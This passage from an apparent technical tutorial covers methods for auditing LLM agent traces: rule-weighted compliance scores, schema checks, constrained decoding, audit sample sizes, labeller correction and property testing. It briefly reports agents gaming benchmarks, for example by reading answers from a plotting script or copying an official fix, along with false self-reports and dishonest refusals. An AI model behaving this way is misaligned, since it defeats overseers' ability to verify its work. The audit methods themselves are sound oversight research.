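The worst alignment for the example deletes all eight events and inserts all eight steps of the procedure, which takes 16 edits. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. An agent that follows the procedure perfectly but looks up the order twice adds a call and a result to the trace. Repairing that trace also takes 2 edits, so its fitness is 1 − 2/18 ≈ 0.89, nearly the same as the score for paying before approval, even though the repeated lookup is harmless.

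The auditor can give some repairs a higher penalty, but here has to raise it for both refunds and approvals. If only inserting or deleting a refund has a penalty of 10, the program moves the approval instead, and the total penalty is still 2. With both at 10, the total is 20 and the fitness drops to about 0.62, while the trace with the repeated lookup scores 0.96.

*AgentLTL* avoids alignments and gives each rule a weight:

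score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules / total weight of all the rules)

The example breaks Rule A and also Rule D, which requires calls and results to alternate. By contrast, a trace in which the agent does everything else correctly but never closes the case breaks only Rule B.

| Weights of Rules A, B, C and D | Refund called before approval | Case never closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
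| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A finance department might choose the weights in the middle row and a customer service department those in the bottom row, in which case they would disagree about which of the two traces is worse. The formula does not resolve this disagreement because, as the paper acknowledges, someone has to choose the weights.

The choice of rules also affects the score. Neither trace contains a refusal, so Rule C never applies and both traces satisfy it by default. Leaving out Rule C would lower the first score in the top row from 0.50 to 0.33. A company could therefore raise its agent's scores by adding rules that seldom apply. One mistake also counts twice here, because failing to wait for an answer broke both Rule A and Rule D. An auditor can use the score to sort traces for review, but should report the verdict on each rule with it.

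### Ordering in the AgentLTL benchmark

The *AgentLTL* benchmark contains 12 workflow templates. In one, an agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and combines the results with a fourth tool. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't rely on what it knows about the subject. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives the rules from the resulting trace. These traces contain 2 to 50 tool calls.

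The rules cover six kinds of error:

- choosing the wrong branch
- using the wrong arguments from the instructions
- making the calls in the wrong overall order
- getting the order of a pair of calls wrong
- making the wrong number of calls
- getting any argument wrong, including computed ones

A check of the overall order has a weight of 4 and a check of exact arguments a weight of 1, so that one arithmetic slip does not ruin the score.

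Seven models each did 360 runs without any live checking.

| Model | Overall order correct | Number of calls correct | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62% | 98% | 0.91 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 89% | 0.87 | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 93% | 0.83 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 94% | 0.79 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 95% | 0.74 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 11% | 87% | 0.62 | 33% |
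| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 86% | 0.60 | 56% |

Every model was weakest on overall order out of the six categories, partly because the test is strict. One misplaced call fails the whole sequence, even if the other 49 are in order, whereas a wrong argument fails only its own check. The high weights magnify the effect, and the same mistake usually also fails the checks on pairs of calls. Those checks account for 55% to 77% of the lost score, depending on the model.

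Many of the ordering errors also did not affect the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the overall order right in only 15% of cases but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs. One explanation in the paper is that models make calls in parallel when the procedure requires them in sequence. This often makes no difference with arithmetic tools, but it would produce the unapproved refund in the example. An auditor should therefore write rules only for the orderings that matter, such as approval before refund, instead of requiring one ideal sequence.

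Qwen3-Next-80B had the opposite problem, with a compliance score of 0.87 but only 43% correct answers. Auditing whether a model followed the procedure gives limited information about whether its answer is correct, and vice versa.

### Checking an answer against the tool results

An agent can follow the right steps and still write something in its answer that it never looked up. *AgentLTL* tests for this by requiring that every entity in the answer appeared in a tool result. If the retailer's agent wrote "we can't refund order 502 because you already returned order 498", the program would search the earlier results for both order numbers.

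In the experiment, three models answered questions about where a particular function or class was defined in one of 16 public software projects. They had one tool that listed folders and another that read files. A program extracted the file paths and code names from each answer and compared them with the files the model had read. A separate language model then read the question, trace and answer, and judged whether the trace supported every claim.

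Over 1,917 traces, the program passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but because both rejected most of them, chance would produce about 75% agreement, and Cohen's kappa was 0.09.

The paper interprets this as the judge treating the program's test as necessary but not sufficient. The figures do not support that. Let x be the percentage of answers that both passed. They disagreed on 22.4% of the answers, so

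(20.9 − x) + (6.4 − x) = 22.4

and x is about 2.5. The judge therefore passed roughly 4% of the answers after the program had rejected them, which is more than half of all the answers it passed. A likely reason is that the judge could accept a file path from a folder listing, while the program required the agent to have opened the file.

The program also passed some answers it should have failed and failed some correct ones. It passed refusals such as "I don't know" because they contain no entities to check. When the researchers told the models to answer only from files they had read, 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals. The program also passed answers that named the wrong file, as long as the agent had opened that file. Under the ordinary instructions, about half of the same model's answers were correct but failed the test.

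No human reviewers decided whether the traces supported the answers, so the study cannot show whether the program or the judge was more accurate. The program has the advantage of listing exactly which names it could not find. For Rule C, it could detect an invented order number in a refusal, but it could not determine whether the agent had given the real reason.

### Outputs that must follow a schema

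Sometimes the auditor checks a document, such as a report that the agent files after each refund. Many companies require such documents in JSON, a text format for structured data, and describe the permitted contents in a schema. The retailer's schema might require a whole number for the order, a number for the amount and a true-or-false value for the approval.

Checking the document takes two steps. A parser uses the grammar of JSON to test whether brackets and quotation marks match and commas are in the right places. A validator then compares the fields with the schema. Both are fast and exact. For the trace in the example, the agent might write

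`{"order": 502, "amount_eur": 80, "approved_before_refund": true}`

This is valid JSON and satisfies the schema, but it is false because the agent called the refund tool before the approval arrived. A schema can require a true-or-false value but cannot check that value against the log. The auditor can check it by running the Rule A machine on the trace and comparing the result with the report. The same kind of check works for any field that restates something in the log.

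Language models now produce valid structures far more reliably than correct contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. In overall averages that give complex schemas more weight, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and only 46.9% of its documents were entirely correct. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

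Those figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong in a way that matters. The scoring required an exact match, so "United States" got no credit where the expected answer was "American", and neither did correct items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They work for companies that sell such tools. Looser matching would still not close a gap this large.

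### Decoding that permits only valid tokens

A developer can also make invalid output impossible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, a program tracks the text so far with an automaton or grammar and removes every token that could not lead to a valid document. The next token then comes from those that remain.

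*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models satisfied the schema in 79% to 93% of tasks, and the fifth always did. With either of two constraint programs, all five reached 100%. One failure in 14 tasks changes a model's rate by about seven percentage points, but there is little doubt about the 100% result because constrained decoding rules out invalid text by design.

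The contents often improved as well. Two models had written a price as the text "4.98" instead of the number 4.98, and the constraint eliminated this error. But in another task, which required a web search and then an email, the smallest model made only the search call, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

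Constraints can also make the contents worse. Suppose the refund agent has no information yet on whether the approval has arrived, and it gives "pending" a probability of 90%, "true" 6% and "false" 4%. If the schema allows only "true" or "false", the program removes "pending" and rescales the rest, which raises "true" to 6/(6 + 4) = 60%. The report will probably say that the refund was approved, and nothing in it will show the agent's uncertainty. The retailer can avoid this by adding "unknown" to the permitted values.

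Measurements of the overall effect vary widely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested asking for JSON and enforcing it separately. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points on three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 25 points on one of them. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found a large gain for one model and a large loss for another.

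| Model | Study | Change in accuracy with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| a weak model that always failed without constraints | *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | +75 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chavan | +16 to +22 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Chavan | +6 to +7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | *Inference for Reasoning Models* | −1 point |
| gpt-oss-20b | *Inference for Reasoning Models* | −4 points (noisy) |
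| Llama-3.1-8B | *Inference for Reasoning Models* | −25 points |
| Hermes-4-405B | *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | −58 points |

The studies used different tasks, so the rows are not directly comparable. Constraints seem to help when a model's main problem is formatting, but they can hurt when it already handles the format well. Model size does not predict the loss, because Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than the larger gpt-oss-20b.

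Results also depend on the grammar and the software. On a set of about 100 JSON tasks, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the task's own schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar, which was better than no constraint. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that JSON Schema does not specify where spaces may go, so two programs can apply the same schema differently, and the extra spaces can change what the model writes next. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats accuracy as a property of the model, prompt, decoding program, schema and validator together, and its test software saves both the raw output and the result of each check.

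If a company uses constrained decoding, every document will be valid unless it is cut off before it is complete. A perfect rate of valid documents is therefore almost no evidence about the model, and the auditor should check the documents' contents instead.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about order while the model is still writing it, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. In the paper's tests on customer service tasks, the system raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that obeyed the rules from 77.4% to 100%. An auditor who checked those traces against the same formal rules would find no violations, even if the rules misstated the company's policy. A useful audit would need a separately written version of the rules, or a person who compares some of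 the traces with the original policy.

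## Choosing which traces to inspect and how many

An auditor who has a reliable check that takes little compute, such as the state machine for Rule A, should run it on every trace to avoid sampling error. Sampling makes sense when a person or an expensive model has to judge something, such as whether a refusal gave the customer the real reason (Rule C).

The auditor can also use quick checks to decide where to sample. Suppose a parser finds a refusal in 10,000 of a log's 100,000 traces. If the auditor drew 60 traces at random from the whole log, only about six would contain a refusal, and the other 54 would satisfy Rule C vacuously. It is better to draw all 60 from the 10,000 traces that contain a refusal. The rates below are therefore shares of the cases in which the agent could have broken the rule.

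### How many clean cases rule out a given rate

Let p be the share of refusals that are dishonest, and let Se be the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of real violations that the reviewer catches. A refusal drawn at random leads to a detected violation with probability p·Se and comes up clean with probability 1 − p·Se. If the auditor draws n refusals independently, all of them come up clean with probability (1 − p·Se)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be at most α, the accepted chance of missing every violation. Taking logarithms gives

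n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p·Se)

For α = 5%, the required numbers are:

| Violation rate to rule out | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 374,000 | about 599,000 |

If a perfect reviewer reads 59 refusals and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are dishonest. For small rates, the number of refusals needed is about 3/(p·Se), where p is the rate to rule out and Se is the reviewer's sensitivity, so halving either one doubles the number to read. The formula assumes that somebody verifies each apparent violation, so that false alarms don't count.

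The bottom row matters for acts that are unacceptable even once, such as leaking a customer database. If an agent does this in one run out of 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 clean traces to rule out that rate, and few companies could have people read that many. Six of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in Anthropic's review contained an incident. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. (The formula gives about 70,000 because it doesn't account for the log being finite.) Because random sampling can't give useful assurance about rare, grave acts, the auditor needs a machine check that covers every trace, or a search of the places where such acts are most likely.

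### A test on benchmark transcripts

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this formula to plan an audit of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test agents. They wanted to know whether a benchmark's traces showed any of four flaws:

- the agent could get at the correct answer without doing the task
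- its tools did not work
- it could pass by guessing
- the task did not make clear what form the answer should take

They wrote prompts, called scanners, that had a language model grade each trace from 0 to 3 for one flaw, and they counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a flag. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they assumed a sensitivity of 80% for people and 50% for scanners, which gives the 74 and 119 traces in the table. They round these to 75 and 120. Their appendix also lists 99 traces for a perfect reviewer and 199 for a scanner with 50% sensitivity to rule out a rate of 2.5%, but those are the numbers for 3%. The formula gives 119 and 239 for 2.5%.

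The researchers then compared the scanners with human reviewers. The reviewers read a larger share of the flagged traces than of the unflagged ones, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all the traces.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 specificity | Flawed traces reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer accessible | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% | 62 |
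| answer format unclear | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% | 20 |
| guessing possible | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% | 19 |
| tools not working | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% | 10 |

Five of the eight measured sensitivities are below the 50% that the appendix assumes and describes as conservative. With a sensitivity of 17%, ruling out a 5% rate would take 351 clean traces instead of 119. The 17% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten flawed traces, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 46%. An auditor should therefore measure a labeller's sensitivity before using it to choose a sample size.

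The scanners found real flaws. In one task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels off the resulting plot. Instead, it opened the plotting script, where the labels were written out, and never ran anything. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks, an agent found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

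Some false alarms came from scanners misunderstanding the task. When a simulated shop customer told the agent which order contained a tablet, the GPT-5.4 scanner treated this as a leaked answer. Benchmarks with few flags rarely had flaws, but some with many flags also had few or none. Agreement between reviewers and scanners may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the test traces.

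### Estimating a rate from a random sample

Once an auditor has found violations, the next question is how common they are. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen refusals and finds that 10 are dishonest. The best estimate of the rate is 5%, and the Wilson interval shows how far off it could plausibly be. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

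For 10 violations in 200 refusals, Wilson's interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for rare events. If the reviewer found no violations in the 200 refusals, it would run from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that every uninspected refusal was honest too. Wilson's interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

### Sampling suspicious cases more heavily

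With a random sample, the reviewer spends most of their time reading honest refusals. If a labeller has already sorted the refusals, the auditor can divide them into groups, called strata, and read a larger share of the suspicious ones. For example, if the labeller flags 600 of the 10,000 refusals, a reviewer could read 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,400.

| Group | Refusals | Read | Dishonest | Each one read stands for | Estimated total |
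|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 600 | 200 | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| not flagged | 9,400 | 200 | 2 | 47 | 94 |

The estimated total is 544 dishonest refusals, or 5.4%. Without the weights, the auditor would report 152 out of 400, or 38%. This method is called inverse-probability weighting because it weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. It works only if every case has some chance of selection, so an auditor who reads only flagged refusals can't draw any conclusions about the other 9,400.

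Much of the uncertainty comes from the two violations in the unflagged group. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 200 is 0.3% to 3.6%, or between about 26 and 336 dishonest refusals that the labeller missed.

Mohl and colleagues used the same design, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged traces from each benchmark. Weighting lowered the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated sensitivity to unclear answer formats from 70% to 25%. The scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 flawed traces in the sample, but each of the six it missed represented many traces that nobody had read.

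The auditor can also sample by risk. For example, a reviewer might read every refusal in a dispute over more than €500, a tenth of those between €100 and €500, and a hundredth of the rest. This makes the audit more likely to catch the costliest violations, but it makes the estimate of the overall violation rate less stable, because each dishonest refusal found in the lowest-value group counts as a hundred.

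### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

If an auditor relies on a labeller's verdicts, the share of cases it flags is not the violation rate. Some flags are false, and some violations go unflagged. With Sp for the specificity, the share of honest refusals that the labeller passes, the expected share of flagged refusals is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

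p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the retailer's labeller flags 23% of the refusals and has the same error rates as the GPT-5.4 scanner for accessible answers, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. The corrected rate of dishonest refusals is (0.23 + 0.84 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.07/0.54, or about 13%. Per 1,000 refusals, the labeller would catch 91 of 130 dishonest ones and wrongly flag 139 of 870 honest ones, for a total of 230 flags.

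The correction depends on how accurately the labeller's error rates were measured. The 95% interval for that scanner's specificity ran from 82% to 86%, which gives corrected rates from about 10% to 16%. Checking more refusals by hand would reduce this uncertainty, but labelling more by machine would not. The corrected rate is much more sensitive to measurement error when the labeller is poor. For the Sonnet scanner for broken tools, the denominator is only 0.17 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimate by roughly ten points. The correction also assumes that the labeller errs as often on this log as on the validation log, which is doubtful if the agent, its customers or its tasks have changed.

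Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that last assumption. The labeller judges all N cases, and people judge a random sample of n from the same log. The estimate is

(share flagged among all N) + (average of human label minus machine label among the n)

where a label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the machine's rate is off and corrects for it. Suppose the labeller flags 6% of the 10,000 refusals. In a random sample of 400, people find 20 dishonest refusals. The labeller catches 18 of them, misses 2 and wrongly flags 4 others. The correction is (2 − 4)/400 = −0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.5%, with a 95% interval from about 4.2% to 6.8%. The human labels alone would give 5%, with an interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. To get the narrower interval without the machine, people would have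 to judge about 1,100 refusals.

However, the method can also make the estimate less precise. If the labeller had wrongly flagged 32 refusals in the sample instead of 4, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. Roughly, the basic method helps only if the labeller's mistakes are rarer than the violations. The GPT-5.4 scanner for accessible answers would not meet this condition, because it disagreed with the reviewers on about 18% of traces and only about 13% had the flaw. A later version of the method gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative, and uses the human labels alone when the machine labels add no information.

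### Cases that share a cause

The formulas above treat each case as a separate piece of evidence, but agents often repeat mistakes. If the retailer's system has the wrong return period for one brand of shoes, the agent may give the same false reason to every customer who bought them.

This matters when the auditor samples whole batches. Suppose the 200 refusals consist of ten from each of 20 product lines. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is

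n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of cases per batch and ρ is the correlation within a batch. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 refusals are worth about 36. A simple random sample of the whole log avoids the problem as long as the auditor makes claims only about that log. It returns if the auditor wants to predict how the agent will treat new product lines.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) warn in *ASSERT* that test cases generated from shared templates can make intervals too narrow, but Mohl and colleagues (2026) suggest that treating such cases as independent can make the intervals too wide. Intervals can be too wide if the auditor deliberately spreads the sample evenly across the templates, since this removes one source of random variation. But if the auditor draws several cases from each of a few templates, the warning about narrow intervals is right.

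### Stopping early

Suppose the auditor plans to read 59 refusals and finds a dishonest one at number 40. Ordinary significance tests are not valid if the auditor then keeps reading until the results look good enough, or stops as soon as they look bad enough. An auditor who recalculates such a test after every case will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

One way to build a test that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with €1 of imaginary money and bets against a claim, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the money can grow only by luck, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α euros is at most α. With α = 5%, the auditor can reject the claim as soon as the money reaches €20.

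Suppose the auditor tests the claim that at least 5% of the refusals are dishonest by betting that the rate is 1%. Each honest refusal multiplies the auditor's money by 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04, and each dishonest one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

| Dishonest refusals found | Refusals read before the auditor can reject a rate of 5% or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73 |
| 1 | 113 |
| 2 | 153 |

A fixed sample needs only 59 refusals if all of them are clean, so this test needs 14 more, but the auditor can continue it after finding a violation. If violations keep turning up, the money shrinks, and the auditor can stop at any time and report that the test did not rule out a rate of 5%.

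*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to auditors who choose what to test next based on what they have already found. The auditor tests the claim that a system performs well enough on every sizeable group of cases. At each step, the auditor picks a group where they suspect the system performs poorly, draws a case from it at random and bets against the claim.

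For the retailer, the claim might be that at least 95% of refusals are honest in every group that makes up at least 5% of the log. If the auditor bets that the honest share is 80%, each dishonest refusal multiplies the auditor's money by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each honest one by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. Three dishonest refusals among the first nine would be enough to reject the claim. The auditor may switch groups at any time, as long as they choose the group before the next verdict.

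In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted weaknesses in a simulated model that answered science questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it after about 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find it themselves usually needed more. In another experiment, the audited system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that was not told the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

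Because the auditor looks for failures, this kind of sample can show that a weak group exists but can't estimate the average violation rate. A pass is harder to interpret, because an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore run a second test, of the claim that this auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a fixed budget of cases. If the test rejects this claim, the system passes. They prove that the probability of a valid test rejecting the claim before the budget is used up can't exceed the test's accepted error rate. In the science experiment, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed models with a planted weakness. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the system unless there is good reason to believe the auditor would have found a weakness.

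### Sampling to save computation

Process mining uses sampling for a different reason, which is that computing an alignment for every trace can be too slow even for a machine. Bauer, van der Aa and Weidlich (2022), in *Sampling and Approximation Techniques for Efficient Process Conformance Checking*, draw traces at random and stop after a certain number in a row have barely changed the result. (This is Martin Bauer, not the Bauer who worked on LTL with three verdicts.) The required number is

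N ≥ z²·(1 − δ)/δ

where δ is the accepted probability that the next trace would still change the result. For δ = 5% and 99% confidence, the paper gives N = 128, although its formula gives 103.

The method estimated overall fitness, the score based on minimal repairs, to within 0.1% of the true value using an average of 681 traces from a public log of 46,616. It was worse at finding everyone involved in violations. On a log of loan applications, a sample of 38% of the traces found only 73% of the employees involved in deviations, though those employees accounted for 97% of the deviations. The log did not record who was authorised to do what, so the researchers classed anyone who rarely performed an activity as unauthorised, which made many of the offenders rare by definition. Even so, an audit sample that estimates an average well can easily miss an employee or agent that broke the rules once.

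Bauer and colleagues also tried to save time by estimating how much repair a new trace needed from a similar one. On the loan log, larger samples made the results worse. Average fitness fell from 0.91 with small samples to 0.84 with large ones, compared with about 0.95 without the shortcut. The shortcut uses the worst case for each difference between traces, so its errors all lower the score, and a larger sample contains more of them.

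*Conformance Checking Approximation using Subset Selection and Edit Distance* (Fani Sani, van Zelst and van der Aalst, 2019) tested an earlier version of the sampling method on eight logs. The method's average error in fitness was only 0.001 to 0.008, but it gave no bound on the error of any particular result. On some logs, it was slower than checking the whole log because it could not spread the work over several processors.

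Their own method does give limits on the repairs a trace needs. It finds the best allowed trace for each of a selection of recorded traces, then compares every other recorded trace with those allowed traces. The closest match gives a maximum, since an allowed trace outside the collection may match better. The length of the trace gives a minimum, because a trace that is two events too short needs at least two insertions. The limits were tight when the same sequences kept recurring. They were loose on a hospital log where the number of distinct sequences was 81% of the number of traces and the sequences were not very similar. Logs of LLM agents may well resemble the hospital log, since a model can do the same job with many different series of tool calls.

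### The population behind a rate

A violation rate describes the cases the auditor sampled from. If the retailer samples December's refusals, the rate describes December's customers, products and agent. If the auditor writes test conversations instead, the rate describes those conversations, and generating more of them makes it more precise but no more relevant to real customers. The rate also doesn't cover what the agent does after inspection ends.

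*ASSERT* shows that the choice of test can change the measured compliance rate. Fogliato and colleagues built a system that turns a written description of a behaviour into test conversations, runs them and has a language model judge the results. Their main example put GPT-5.5 through 120 conversations designed to tempt it to deceive a simulated user. The judge rated it compliant with all the criteria in 82% of them. When a different model played the user, the figure rose above 90%. Repeating the original test three times gave between 82% and 87%, so chance alone probably does not explain the increase.

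Changing the judge had an even larger effect. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge rated compliant. All three judges rated the same 120 conversations for each system.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first according to one judge and last according to another. Similar totals can also hide disagreement. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score but disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. A 90% Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. The interval around the original 82% runs from about 76% to 87%, which excludes the 95% that Grok 4.3 gave the same conversations.

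False alarms add up across criteria just as they do across the events of a trace. In *ASSERT*, a conversation fails if it breaks any one of up to ten criteria. With k criteria and an independent false alarm rate of α on each, a conversation with no violations fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which is 18% for ten criteria and a rate of 2%. An honest system would then appear to comply 82% of the time, the same score that GPT-5.5 received. This match doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was honest, because nobody measured the judge's error rate on each criterion, and real errors are rarely independent. Still, splitting one rule into several can lower the measured compliance rate even if the agent behaves as before. An auditor can limit this problem by reporting a separate rate for each rule and correcting it for the labeller's mistakes on that rule.

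## Testing a very long trace by reading parts of it

Choosing among traces doesn't help when the log is one very long trace. Suppose the retailer leaves an agent running for a month, and the agent records two million tool calls, results and messages in that run. If a person or a language model has to interpret each event, the auditor can read only small parts of the trace. Property testing, a branch of computer science, studies what the auditor can conclude from those parts.

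### What it means to be far from conforming

An auditor who reads only part of a trace cannot reliably find an isolated fault. If one event out of two million breaks a rule, an auditor who reads 1,000 events at random has a 0.05% chance of seeing it. Property testing therefore addresses the easier problem of distinguishing traces that conform from traces that are far from conforming.

The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two traces of the same length differ. A trace of n events is *ε-far* from a specification if its Hamming distance from every trace that the specification allows is at least εn. With ε = 1%, the retailer's trace is ε-far if making it conform would require replacing at least 20,000 of its two million events.

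A *property tester* is a randomised procedure that reads a few positions of a trace and accepts or rejects it. It must accept every conforming trace and reject every ε-far trace with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for a trace that breaks the rule but is not ε-far.

A rejection therefore proves that the trace breaks the rule, while an acceptance means only that an ε-far trace would probably have been rejected. The figure of 2/3 is a convention, and an auditor who wants more certainty can repeat the test. The probability that three independent runs all miss an ε-far trace is at most 1/27, or about 4%.

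### Testing Rule D with 110 reads

Rule D requires tool calls and tool results to alternate. Once the auditor has removed the messages, only one sequence of any given length conforms, with calls in the odd positions and results in the even positions. The distance from conforming is therefore the number of positions that hold the wrong kind of event.

If the trace is 1%-far, at least 1% of its positions are wrong, so a random read has at least a 1% chance of finding one. The probability that k random reads all miss is at most 0.99ᵏ. For k = 110 this is 33.1%, so 110 reads detect a 1%-far trace with probability at least 2/3. Raising the probability to 95% takes 299 reads.

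These numbers are the same for a trace of ten thousand events and a trace of ten billion. It also takes 299 clean refusals to rule out a violation rate of 1%, because the calculation is the same when a single event can reveal the fault.

In practice, the auditor needs to know whether a given call's position is odd or even once the messages are removed. Raw logs seldom record that position, so someone has to build an index first. This requires a pass over the whole log, and a program could check Rule D completely during the same pass. So although Rule D illustrates the method well, the method is a poor way to check it.

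### Why a fixed number of reads is enough

Rule D is not a special case. In 2001, Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues, in *Regular Languages are Testable with a Constant Number of Queries*, proved that every regular language has a property tester whose number of reads does not depend on the length of the trace. It depends only on ε and on the rule. (The theorem does not extend to every context-free grammar, as Jackman, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2026) explain in *Query Complexity of Testing Structured Parenthesis Languages*.)

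The proof relies on *blocking factors*, short stretches of events that cannot occur in any conforming trace. For Rule D, two calls in a row are a blocking factor. A tester that finds one can reject the trace without reading anything else.

A rule with longer blocking factors shows the argument better. Suppose the retailer's agent can open a maintenance session and, during the session, use a toggle command to switch the fraud filter on or off. The agent must leave the filter in the state it was in when the session began, so every session must contain an even number of toggles. Sessions must not overlap, and toggles outside a session don't matter. A finite automaton for this *filter rule* needs three states besides the failed one: outside a session, inside with an even number of toggles so far, and inside with an odd number. The automaton can get from any of these three states to any other,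 which makes it *strongly connected*.

*The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (Bathie, Fijalkow and Mascle, 2025) gives a version of the proof with explicit numbers. We go through the trace from left to right and make a mark as soon as the stretch since the last mark becomes a blocking factor. Without its last event, each stretch could still occur in a conforming trace. We can therefore repair the trace by replacing a few events after each mark with ones that take the automaton from the state where one stretch ends to a state where the next can begin. Such a path always exists because the automaton is strongly connected.

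If the automaton has m states, each of these bridges needs at most 3m² events. A trace with k marks also needs one at the beginning and one at the end, so the whole repair replaces at most 3m²(k + 2) events. But an ε-far trace can't be repaired with fewer than εn replacements. It follows that

k ≥ εn/(3m²) − 2

so a trace that is far from conforming must contain many separate blocking factors. They cannot all be long either, because they don't overlap and have to fit into n events. With B = 12m²/ε, an ε-far trace of at least B events contains at least n/B separate blocking factors that are each no longer than B.

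For the filter rule at ε = 10%, B is 12 × 9/0.1 = 1,080. If the trace of two million events is 10%-far, it contains at least 1,850 separate blocking factors of at most 1,080 events each.

### What the general method costs

The tester doesn't know how long the blocking factors are. If each is a single event, a random position has only about a 1/B chance of hitting one, so the tester needs many reads, but each can be short. If each is about B events long, almost any position lies inside one, but the tester has to read a long window around that position to see the whole blocking factor.

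The algorithm by Bathie and colleagues covers both cases, and everything in between, by reading windows of many lengths. Each time the length roughly doubles, the number of windows halves. Their published constants give these numbers for a three-state automaton at ε = 10%:

| Events in each window | Number of windows | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,374 | 7,122 |
| 17 | 297 | 5,049 |
| 129 | 38 | 4,902 |
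| 1,025 | 5 | 5,125 |
| 4,097 | 2 | 8,194 |
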